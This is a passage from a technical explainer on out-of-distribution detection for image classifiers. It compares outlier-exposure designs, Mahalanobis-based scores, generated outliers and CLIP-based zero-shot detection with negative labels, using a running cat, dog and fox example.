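| 768 | 768 | 39 | 777 | 56% |

The fox is equally unusual in every row, but in the last one the ordinary variation in 767 other directions makes the difference hard to detect. We can't tell from the cats which direction to keep, because they vary equally in all of them. A photograph of a wolf or a fire hydrant might stand out in a different direction.

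Relative Mahalanobis distance and *ViM* are designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions using ID data alone. When Li and colleagues tested them on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, both methods improved on ordinary Mahalanobis distance for ResNets, but for vision transformers they barely helped or did worse. Choosing the components using OOD images beat both methods on every network and, for the vision transformers, removed nearly all the error that appeared avoidable based on the linear oracle.

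Combining different kinds of score didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and MSP on a common scale and added them. The combined score beat each score alone on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

A better description of the known classes may even make detection worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that follows a Gaussian with variance one, with mean 0 for ID inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs. A detector that uses the distance from the true ID mean has an AUROC of 86%. Using the distance from a point far to the left instead raises the AUROC to 92%, because this ranks inputs from left to right and the OOD inputs lie mostly on the right. That point is a poor estimate of the ID mean, and the detector would do very badly if the OOD inputs lay on the left.

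The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussians used to compute Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced their covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved even as the Gaussians fit ID images steadily worse.

In the calculation above, the fox differed from cats in just one direction. If it differed by three standard deviations in 50 directions, its squared distance would rise by 450 instead of 9, and the AUROC would be practically 100% even with all 768 directions in use. An unselective distance therefore works well when unknown inputs differ from the known classes in many ways at once. House numbers and CIFAR-10 objects probably do, which would explain the AUROCs of 97% and more on frozen DINO features. Larger pretrained models may also represent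 more of the differences between similar animals, which would explain why the large DINOv3 did so much better than the small one on SSB-hard and NINCO.

The objection still applies to the hardest cases, such as ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector fell short of the linear oracle even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Li and colleagues' ten-point figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the number of components using the same OOD images on which they measured the improvement. It is best interpreted as the gain from knowing the unknown inputs in advance.

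Sometimes people know in advance what some of the unknown inputs will look like. If the owner of a pet-photo site keeps finding foxes among the uploads, they could use some of those photos to choose which directions in feature space the detector should rely on. This would probably help it detect wolves and coyotes too, but it could make the detector worse at rejecting images of wallpaper.

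## When does training an "other" class on examples work?

The owner of the pet-photo site could also train the classifier to recognise the collected foxes as neither cats nor dogs. The foxes would then be outlier examples, meaning training inputs from outside the K classes. Outlier examples turn OOD detection into ordinary supervised learning, which works well on inputs that resemble the training set. But the owner can't collect examples of everything people might upload, so the hard part is rejecting kinds of picture that the outlier examples don't include.

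### Four designs and their losses

Four designs are common. For the cat-and-dog probe, they look like this.

| Design | Outputs | Target for a dog | Target for a fox | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" class | Softmax over cat, dog and other | "Dog" | "Other" | One minus the probability of "other" |
| Known-or-unknown classifier | Softmax over cat and dog, plus a separate yes-or-no output | "Dog" and "known" | "Unknown" | Probability of "known" |
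| Outlier exposure | Softmax over cat and dog | "Dog" | 50% cat, 50% dog | Largest probability |
| Independent outputs | One yes-or-no output per class | No to cat, yes to dog | No to both | Largest "yes" probability |

In the losses below, E_in is an average over ID training examples with labels y, E_out is an average over outlier examples, and λ sets how much the outliers count. An "other" class adds a (K+1)-th logit to the softmax:

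$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}\right]$$

*ViM*'s virtual logit has the same place in the softmax, but it comes from a formula instead of outlier examples.

A known-or-unknown classifier, also called a binary discriminator, computes one logit g and turns it into a probability that the input is known, q = σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The K-way classifier has its own loss.

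$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log q\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\log(1-q)\right]$$

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds no output. It trains the existing softmax to spread its probability evenly over the K labels whenever it receives an outlier:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right]$$

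Independent outputs replace the softmax with K separate yes-or-no decisions, whose probabilities needn't add up to one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[-\log\sigma(f_y) - \sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(f_k)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\big(1-\sigma(f_k)\big)\Big]$$

A classifier with a separate yes/no output for each label can assign both labels to a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but it still needs outlier examples. If every training image shows exactly one cat or one dog, the ideal "cat" output is one minus the ideal "dog" output, so the classifier has to label a fox as one or the other.

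A classifier can mix the designs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, gives a network five outputs for known classes and a sixth yes-or-no output for OOD images. Adding an output to an already fine-tuned network disrupted its learned features, so the study restarted training from ImageNet weights. A frozen feature extractor avoids this problem because adding an output can't change its features.

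The choice of design matters more when the only trainable part is a linear layer. In the three-feature example from the previous section, cats are at (1, 0, 0), dogs at (−1, 0, 0), and a fox at (1, 3, 0), and the logits are 4z₁ for "cat" and −4z₁ for "dog". Outlier exposure has to make the fox's two logits equal, which it can do by changing the formulas to 4(z₁ − z₂/3) and −4(z₁ − z₂/3). The logits for the cats and dogs stay the same. An "other" class can keep both original formulas and add a third logit, such as 4z₂ − 2.

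| Input | Features | After outlier exposure | Probability of "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | "Cat", 99.97% | 0.2% |
| Fox | (1, 3, 0) | 50% each | 99.8% |
| Twice as far in the same direction | (1, 6, 0) | "Dog", 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| The opposite direction | (1, −3, 0) | "Cat", almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A two-class probe depends on a single direction in feature space, and outlier exposure can only change the angle of that direction. The change is right for the fox but too large for the input in the third row, which the probe confidently labels "dog". The "other" output has its own direction, so its probability keeps rising for inputs farther along it. Neither design rejects the last input, because no outlier example was on the same side as that input.

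### What the ideal "other" output estimates

Suppose a share π of the training examples are outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is one of them is

$$P(\text{other}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{outlier})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{outlier}) + (1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{known})} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{known})}{p(x\mid\text{outlier})}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a sufficiently flexible network trained on unlimited data would output exactly this number for the "other" class. The number depends on how many outlier examples there are, through π, and on which ones they are, through r.

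An input with r = 4 is four times as likely under the known classes as under the outliers. If half the training examples are outliers, its probability of being "other" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.20. If only 5% of the uploads are outliers once the classifier is in use, the correct probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 4) = 0.013.

The owner can make this correction without retraining. The odds of an outlier fall from 1:1 in training to 1:19 in use, so subtracting log 19 (about 2.94) from the "other" logit gives the corrected probability. The inputs keep the same ranking by probability of "other", so the AUROC stays the same, but the correction changes which inputs get "other" as their most probable label. Without it, a classifier that outputs its most probable label will reject too many cats and dogs, because half its training data were outliers.

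A poor choice of outlier examples is harder to correct. Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a density of 1, in arbitrary units, under the distribution of the known classes, cats and dogs. If the outlier examples are mostly furniture, buildings and food, the wolf's density under their distribution might be 0.05. With equal numbers of known and outlier examples, the ideal probability of "other" is then 0.05/1.05, or 5%. If the outlier examples are instead foxes and coyotes, the wolf's density might be 10, and the probability is 10/11, or 91%. Each probability is correct for its training set, but only the second is useful to someone who wants to reject wolves.

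Detectors that use no outlier examples also depend on an assumption about how outliers are distributed. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the outliers are uniform noise, the ideal known-or-unknown classifier ranks inputs exactly by their density under the known classes. The same algebra applies in feature space. The label-free Mahalanobis distance M₀ ranks inputs by the density of one Gaussian, so it amounts to an ideal "other" class trained on outliers spread evenly over the region that the features can occupy, although real outliers such as foxes and wallpaper are spread unevenly.

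### Designs that share an optimum

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the ideal solution for several of these losses. The "other" class and the known-or-unknown classifier have the same optimum because one minus the probability of "other" is P(known | x). Energy training adjusts a classifier until known inputs have low energy and outliers have high energy. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its optimum is equivalent to that of the other two methods, with energy a linear function of P(known | x).

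Outlier exposure has a different optimum. At a given x, the training examples are a mixture. A share P(known | x) of them have ordinary labels, and the rest have the uniform target 1/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average target:

$$p_k = P(\text{known}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{known}) + \frac{1 - P(\text{known}\mid x)}{K}$$

The largest of these probabilities mixes two kinds of doubt, whether the input is known and which label it has. A third score does this too. It takes the largest known-class probability from a classifier that also has an "other" class. Writing m for the largest value of P(k | x, known), the three ideal scores are

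$$s_1 = P(\text{known}\mid x), \qquad s_2 = P(\text{known}\mid x)\,m, \qquad s_3 = P(\text{known}\mid x)\left(m-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

Training a separate yes/no output for each class also leads to s₂ if each training image has one label, because the ideal "yes" probability for class k is P(known | x) · P(k | x, known).

| Photograph | P(known) | m | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
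| Dog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cat beside a dog | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Fox | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Even with perfect training, outlier exposure ranks the fox above the photograph of both pets. With two classes and m at 0.5, s₃ is always 0.5, regardless of the probability that the input is known. The other two scores rank these photographs correctly, though s₂ does so only by a small margin.

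Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the designs by training the same network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with each loss. The outlier examples came from OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs. The table gives FPR95, and its last column is the average over seven OOD sets not used in training.

| Training and score | New OpenImages photographs | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
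| No outliers, MSP | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| "Other" class, s₁ | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| "Other" class, s₂ | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Known-or-unknown, s₁ | 0.04% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Known-or-unknown with classifier, s₂ | 0.6% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 16.0% |

All the designs cut the average FPR95 by well over half. Much of the improvement came from easy sets such as noise and pictures of classrooms, where FPR95 dropped to nearly zero. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, outlier exposure improved on the ordinary classifier by only six points, and both designs that used s₁ did worse than training without outliers.

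This is probably because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same web collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. A network can learn to recognise OpenImages photographs partly by their style, and style doesn't distinguish one CIFAR set from the other. On other images from that collection, the "other" class with s₁ has an FPR95 of 56% and the ordinary classifier has 53%, which fits this explanation. Multiplying by m helps because the classifier's own uncertainty doesn't depend on the style of the outliers.

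The designs in the table all had an average FPR95 between 18% and 20% across five combinations of known classes and outlier examples, compared with 61% when training without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider no design clearly best. For an unfamiliar situation, they recommend either an "other" class or a known-or-unknown classifier, scored with s₂, as the safest option.

They also found that the known-or-unknown classifier did better when it shared a network with the K-way classifier. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 84% with a separate network and 78% with a shared one. A probe on frozen features can't benefit from this, because the two losses affect each other only through trainable weights that both outputs share, and a frozen feature extractor has none. However, freezing the features lets the owner add a known-or-unknown output at any time without changing any cat or dog labels.

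### Generated outliers

In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) tried to fill the gaps between real outlier examples with artificial ones. Their method trains a known-or-unknown classifier D against a generator G, and both work on feature vectors instead of images.

1. Feed random noise n to the generator, which turns it into an artificial feature vector.
2. Train D to label the features of known images "known", and those of real outliers and generated vectors "unknown".
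3. Train G to produce vectors that D labels "known".
4. Repeat, saving copies of D along the way.
5. Keep the copy that best separates known images from a validation set of real outliers.

$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\log D(z)\right] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\log(1-D(z))\right] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\log(1-D(G(n)))\right]$$

The last step is necessary because a perfect generator would produce exactly the features of known images. D would then have to call the same vectors both known and unknown and would become useless. The best copy of D therefore comes from before the end of training, and Kong and Ramanan found that the training error doesn't indicate which copy is best.

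The main test used the 200 TinyImageNet classes as the known classes and took features from a ResNet-18 trained on them. Outliers came from CIFAR, house numbers, MNIST digits or Cityscapes street scenes. The table averages the reported AUROCs separately for tests where the test outliers came from the same set as the training or validation outliers and for the twelve pairs where they came from different sets.

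| Method | Same outlier set | Different outlier set |
|---|---|---|
| Known-or-unknown classifier on pixels | 99.9% | 51% |
| Known-or-unknown classifier on features | 99.1% | 89% |
| *OpenGAN*, real outliers only for choosing the copy | 99.7% | 98% |
| *OpenGAN*, real outliers in training | 99.9% | 98% |

The classifier trained on pixels did not generalize to a different set of outliers. After training with CIFAR images as outliers, its AUROC on digits was 10%, so it nearly always ranked the digits as more familiar than the known classes. Training on features instead solved most of the problem, although the classifier trained with CIFAR outliers still reached an AUROC of only 70% on street scenes. Artificial outliers closed most of the remaining gap. *OpenGAN* had the same average AUROC whether it trained on real outliers or used them only to select a copy of the classifier.

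Real outliers mattered much more in a second test, which involved labelling each pixel of a street scene. The unknown pixels showed things outside the 19 standard classes, such as strollers, and the training outliers were pixels of the same kind from other scenes. The version of *OpenGAN* with only artificial outliers had an AUROC of 70.9%, while a plain known-or-unknown classifier had 86.1% and the full method had 88.5%. The plain classifier did worse than the artificial-only version when it was trained on unknown pixels from ten images, but better with fifty. So real outliers are worth collecting if they resemble the ones that will appear in use. Otherwise, artificial outliers are more useful.

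An "other" class beat the known-or-unknown classifier on the TinyImageNet task, with an average AUROC of 93.6% against 91.8%, but lost to it on street pixels, reaching only 75.5%. Kong and Ramanan suggest that it did worse on street pixels because the network had to balance "other" against all 19 classes, whereas the known-or-unknown classifier trained on a more even mix of known and unknown pixels.

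### Choosing a detector on the test outliers

Some of *OpenGAN*'s results are too optimistic. In one experiment, Kong and Ramanan split single datasets into known and unknown classes, such as six known MNIST digits and four unknown ones. They trained without the unknown classes, but used a validation set that contained them to choose the best saved copy of the discriminator, then reported AUROC on the same set. *OpenGAN* scored 97.3% on CIFAR images, against 80.1% for nearest neighbours. Kong and Ramanan tuned every method on these sets for fairness, but *OpenGAN* had many saved copies to choose from, while a nearest-neighbour score has nothing to tune.

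Zhang and colleagues list *OpenGAN* among several works that tuned settings on test data. The cross-dataset average of 98% is less affected by this tuning, because the outliers used for selection came from a different collection.

Another kind of leak occurs when the training and test outliers share classes. If both include foxes, the experiment measures how well a classifier recognises foxes. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their OpenOOD benchmark had this flaw, which made OOD detection "a trivial supervised classification problem". In version 1.5, the training, validation and test outliers come from separate classes. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the training outliers are images from the other 800.

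### A few examples of each outlier class

Training on the same classes that the classifier will have to reject can also make sense. For example, a team that keeps finding foxes among its uploads wants to detect foxes, but may have only a few pictures of them. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested how well a detector using pretrained features works when it is trained on only a few pictures of the classes to reject.

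They used a vision transformer with a convolutional first stage, pretrained on ImageNet-21K with labels. They fitted a linear classifier to its features, with one output for each known class and one for each outlier class. They repeated the outlier images often enough to balance the classes, and scored each input by adding the probabilities of the known classes. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the task and the ten CIFAR-10 classes as OOD.

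| Images per outlier class | Frozen features | Features first fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Without outlier images, Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned features reached an AUROC of 96.2%. Adding one outlier image per class, ten in total, removed about two thirds of the remaining error. On frozen features, increasing the number of images per class from one to ten removed more than half the error. With the datasets swapped, the frozen features had a higher AUROC with one image per class, 94.4%, but that required a hundred outlier images because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes.

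Newer features reduce the need for such examples. Barkley and colleagues reached 94.3% on the same CIFAR-100 task with a frozen DINOv3 large model and ReSCOPED, a detector that uses no outliers. That is better than Fort's result for frozen features with two outlier images per class and slightly worse than the result with ten. No experiment has added outlier images to DINOv3 in the same way, so we don't know whether combining the two improvements would help further.

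The transformer had also been pretrained on images of the outlier classes. ImageNet-21K has labels for aeroplanes, cats, frogs and ships, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes, so pretraining had probably already grouped each outlier class into a cluster. Fort and colleagues don't discuss this overlap. One picture of a frog is enough to find an existing cluster, but one example may not be enough for classes that the pretraining labels never separated, such as two kinds of skin lesion.

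Fort and colleagues' experiment on bacterial DNA doesn't have this problem, because they pretrained the transformer without labels, by having it predict hidden letters in DNA sequences. They then fine-tuned it on ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011. The unknown inputs came from sixty kinds discovered after 2016. Training on ten examples of each raised the AUROC from 77% to 86%. So a few examples can help even without overlapping pretraining labels, though the detector remained much less reliable than on CIFAR.

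Fort and colleagues also put all the outliers into a single "other" class. This worked almost as well on fine-tuned features, but on frozen ones the separate labels mattered more. The geometry of a linear softmax may explain part of the difference. The classifier gives "other" a probability above some threshold t exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k - f_{\text{other}}} < \frac{1-t}{t}$$

Each exponent is a linear function of the features, so the left side is convex, and so is the region where it stays below a limit. If the classifier rejects two inputs, it must therefore also reject any input whose features lie on the straight line between theirs. A single "other" class for foxes and aeroplanes would reject a dog whose features lay between the two. Separate outputs for "fox" and "aeroplane" would avoid this, as would a small nonlinear network on top of the frozen features.

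### Outliers unlike the training examples

Li and colleagues tested an "other" class on outliers that differed from the ones used in training. They trained a ResNet-18 with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers, then tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100. The model assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the "other" class, but didn't reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues compared the classes using BERT's representations of their names and found that the "other" class worked when a new class was close in meaning to the training outliers.

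If a classifier has a porcupine class and an "other" class trained on pictures of things like cups and skyscrapers, Bayes' rule predicts that even the ideal "other" output for a picture of a hamster would be close to zero. Such a picture is unlikely under the porcupine class, but far less likely under the "other" class. Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class needs training examples that represent the OOD inputs it will receive in use, and that getting them is often unrealistic. Their example is self-driving cars, where each unexpected object on the road may be new.

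The experiment is an extreme case, with two kinds of outlier and a network that had learned from only four kinds of object. Such limited training does little to make a network represent what distinguishes a hamster from a porcupine. A foundation model does represent many such differences, but an "other" class won't necessarily use them. If the features of different classes are at right angles, as in the idealised calculation for the fox, and there are no biases, a hamster's logit is zero for every output, including "other".

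All K + 1 outputs therefore get the same probability. "Other" gets one third with two known classes but only about 1% with a hundred, in which case s₁ is about 99% and the hamster looks almost certainly known. But the largest known-class probability is also about 1%, so s₂ is very low and the detector can reject the hamster. This supports the recommendation of Bitterwolf and colleagues to use s₂ on frozen features. The cups and skyscrapers barely help in this idealised case, because the K-way probe trained without them would also give the hamster a low top probability. On real features the hamster would somewhat resemble porcupines, and both scores would be less clear-cut.

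The evidence from real foundation models is incomplete. Li and colleagues' linear oracle is a known-or-unknown classifier fitted to frozen, broad features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Its error of just over 5% on ImageNet-OOD shows that the design can work well on a hard task if the training and test outliers come from the same source. It may do worse on outliers from a different source, because Li and colleagues found that the best principal components for one OOD set were poor for another. Fort's experiment also used the same outlier classes in training and testing, and Kong and Ramanan's features came from a network trained only on the task. None of these studies fitted an "other" output to frozen CLIP or DINO features with one group of outlier classes and tested it on another, which is the test the owner of the pet-photo site most needs.

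### The cost in accuracy

Training a whole network on outliers can make it worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using TIN-597, an image set from OpenOOD v1.5, as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most OOD sets, though not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But it lowered accuracy on known classes, and by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, which included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other collections.

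Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. Uncertainty alone can't explain it, because a network can give "cat" a probability of 30% and still rank it first, so the order of the labels must have changed too. Some shifted cats may have resembled the outliers, and the loss trains the network to give every label the same probability on outliers.

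Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used different outliers and stronger image augmentation, found no such loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% without, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.2% in both cases. The two studies therefore don't fully agree about known images, and they can't be compared on shifted ones because Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't test covariate shift.

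For a probe on frozen features, the side effects of training on outlier examples depend on the design. A separate known-or-unknown output doesn't change the cat and dog labels, but it can reject pictures it should accept, such as a sketched cat when the outlier examples included many drawings. An "other" class or outlier exposure changes the weights that decide between cats and dogs, so the owner should check accuracy again on blurred, dark and otherwise unusual pictures of both.

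### Finding or making outlier examples

The most relevant outliers to train on are those the classifier has already received and mishandled. Fort and colleagues describe a team that regularly retrains its model and adds each outlier it detects to the training set, which gradually adapts the detector to the inputs people actually submit. This method can't help with the first example of a new kind of outlier, such as the first fox, and it over-represents outliers that somebody noticed. Outliers that the detector confidently accepts are the hardest to collect this way, so someone should also review a random sample of the accepted uploads.

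Large collections offer more variety. The usual source used to be 80 Million Tiny Images, until its creators withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead. Such collections also contain cats and dogs, and it is easy to miss some when removing them. If a share c of the outlier examples are really known images, drawn from the same distribution as the rest, then

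$$r(x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{known})}{(1-c)\,p(x\mid\text{true outlier}) + c\,p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

This can never exceed 1/c. With c = 10% and a training set that is half outliers, even the clearest cat gets at least a 1/11 (9%) probability of being "other". But r still rises whenever the ratio of known density to true outlier density rises, so the ideal ranking of inputs doesn't change. Uneven contamination does more damage. For example, if the leftover pets are mostly chihuahuas, the classifier will learn to reject chihuahuas.

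Outliers close to the known classes are harder to find but probably more useful. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) generated near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and used them for outlier exposure. It compared the resulting networks with ones that used house numbers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, testing them all on TinyImageNet. It concluded that near-OOD images can improve detectors as well as test them. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen set of outliers may miss the fine distinctions of a task, and that training one classifier to handle varied outliers can lower its accuracy on known images. It needs no real outliers because it creates artificial OOD features from the features of known images.

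VOS makes outliers by fitting Gaussians to the features of the known classes and sampling points from the edges of those Gaussians. MixOE blends images from the known classes with outlier images to produce examples in between.

Points sampled around the edge of a class can't train a linear "other" output. The region assigned to a linear output is convex, and a convex region that contains points on every side of the class must also contain the class. Separating these points from the class requires a nonlinear layer, such as the small network in *OpenGAN*. Even then, a classifier that rejects points on every side of a class has learned something close to a distance from it. It has no more information than Mahalanobis distance about which directions distinguish foxes from dogs, because all its examples came from the same known images.

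Images of real foxes do provide that information, and sometimes the class name alone is enough. Fort and colleagues also gave CLIP only the names of the outlier classes, with no images.

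## Can words stand in for images of the missing classes?

CLIP can work from names alone because it accepts any text as a label. Fort and colleagues added the names of the outlier classes to the label list and scored each image by the total probability of the known names. The owner of the pet-photo site could add "fox" to the list in the same way. This approach only covers classes that somebody thought of in advance, so later methods search for useful words automatically.

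### A list of labels is still a closed set

CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and it classifies an image by choosing the label text that fits it best.

1. Put each label into a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns it into a vector e_k of length one.
2. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector z, also of length one.
3. Compute the similarity s_k between the photograph and each label.
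4. Divide the similarities by a temperature τ and apply a softmax.

$$s_k = z \cdot e_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images for the task. It is a linear probe without biases whose weight vectors, e_k/τ, come from the text encoder. Like other linear probes, it therefore can't output "neither".

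Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog", and the temperature is 0.01. The logits are 24 and 22, so "cat" gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the list also contains "fox", with a similarity of 0.29, then "cat" and "dog" together get

$$\frac{e^{24}+e^{22}}{e^{24}+e^{22}+e^{29}} = 0.008$$

CLIP's image features are the same whether or not the word "fox" is on the list. CLIP recognises the fox in both cases, but it can only label the image "fox" if the word is on the list.

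In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) measured how often this goes wrong. They tested six models that, like CLIP, represent images and text in the same space. They ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through every model twice, once with all thousand labels and once with the correct label removed. Every answer in the second test is wrong, so the model should be less confident than when it was right in the first. The table uses the top softmax probability as the score. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the correct answers.

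| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7% | 46.2% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 48.1% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 52.8% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 54.7% |

CLIP's precision would be 38% if it accepted every image, so the threshold achieves little. With the threshold, CLIP still accepts about 34,000 of the 50,000 images whose label is missing. Precision depends on the mix of images, so it would be much higher on a site where unknown images are rare. The test is also unusually hard. When "red fox" is removed, the list still contains three other kinds of fox, and confidently labeling a red fox "kit fox" is a less serious mistake than labeling it "cat".

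### Why not list everything?

As Miller and colleagues added words to CLIP's list of labels, both accuracy and the detection of unknown images got worse, even though a list of every noun would in principle have a label for every object. The added words came from WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning, and were related to the ImageNet classes but were not their closest relatives. Because CLIP's similarities are noisy, a wrong label sometimes scores higher than the right one, and each extra word adds another chance of this.

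The added words in that experiment counted as ordinary answers, so an image with no correct label was still an error if the model gave it one of the new words. The pet-photo site, though, can treat "fox", "coyote" and "jackal" all as "reject", so CLIP doesn't have to choose correctly among them. Words used this way are called negative labels.

Miller and colleagues also tested a crude version that used random strings such as "braxl" as negative labels. With 2,500 strings, ImageBind rejected more than half the images whose label was missing, but its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4% because some strings also scored higher than correct labels. CLIP rejected only 30% of the images with missing labels and lost almost five points of accuracy. For some models, the strings mostly rejected low-confidence images that a confidence threshold would have rejected anyway. It is surprising that random strings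 work at all, and the choice of words evidently matters.

### Maximum concept matching

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposed the simplest zero-shot detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), which adds no words. MCM is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) computed from the similarities above.

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

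The main difference from ordinary zero-shot classification is the temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 instead of 0.01. CLIP's similarities differ by only a few hundredths, so at this temperature all the probabilities are close to 1/K. They are useless as probabilities, but a detector only needs their order. When the differences are small compared with τ, the score is approximately

$$\log S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau} - \log K$$

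where s̄ is the average similarity over all the labels. MCM at a temperature of 1 therefore measures how far the best label stands out from the average one. At 0.01, the score depends mostly on the gap between the best label and its closest rivals.

This matters for labels that resemble each other. Suppose a classifier has a thousand labels, and a photograph of a husky has a similarity of 0.30 to both "husky" and "malamute" and 0.20 to every other label. A photograph of an unknown object has a similarity of 0.28 to one label and 0.20 to the rest.

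| Temperature | Husky | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.001105 | 0.001083 |

At the lower temperature, the unknown object ranks above the husky because "husky" and "malamute" split the probability. The higher temperature corrects the order. With only two labels, the temperature doesn't affect the ranking, since both scores depend on the gap between the two similarities.

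Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the task and averaged results over plants from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes and a set of textures. MCM on CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an FPR95 of 38%, compared with 54% for MSP on a linear probe fitted to the same model's features. The probe was far more accurate on known images (84% against 73%), another case where higher accuracy did not bring better rejection. But energy on the probe had an FPR95 of 29%, so zero-shot detection does better only if the probe is used with a poor scoring method.

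MCM also did very well, with an AUROC of 98.7%, when ten ImageNet classes were known and twenty similar ones were unknown, such as dogs and wolves. But with the thousand labels of ImageNet-1K, its AUROC on the near-OOD sets is only 60%, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). With so many labels, almost any unknown object resembles one of them.

### Mining negative labels

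NegLabel, published in 2024, takes negative labels from a large vocabulary. It needs only the names of the known classes.

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet and remove the known labels.
2. Turn every remaining word into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Measure how similar each word is to the known labels.
4. Keep the most dissimilar words, 10,000 by default, as negative labels.
5. Score an image by the share of the softmax that goes to the known labels.

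$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

Here s_i⁻ is the image's similarity to the i-th negative label. Fort and colleagues used the same score, but with the true names instead of mined words. NegLabel can also divide the words into random groups, compute the score with each group and average the results.

The fourth step creates a problem for the fox photograph, because a rule that prefers dissimilar words may well drop "fox", which is close to "dog" in meaning. The next table compares the results for the fox photograph and a photograph of a dog under different sets of negative labels. The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog", 0.21 to "cat", 0.22 to "fox", 0.23 to "coyote" and 0.29 to "puppy". The fox photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "coyote" and 0.23 to "puppy". Unrelated words have a similarity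 of 0.15 to both photographs.

| Negative labels | Score of the fox | Score of the dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Fox" | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| "Coyote" | 0.05 | 0.993 |
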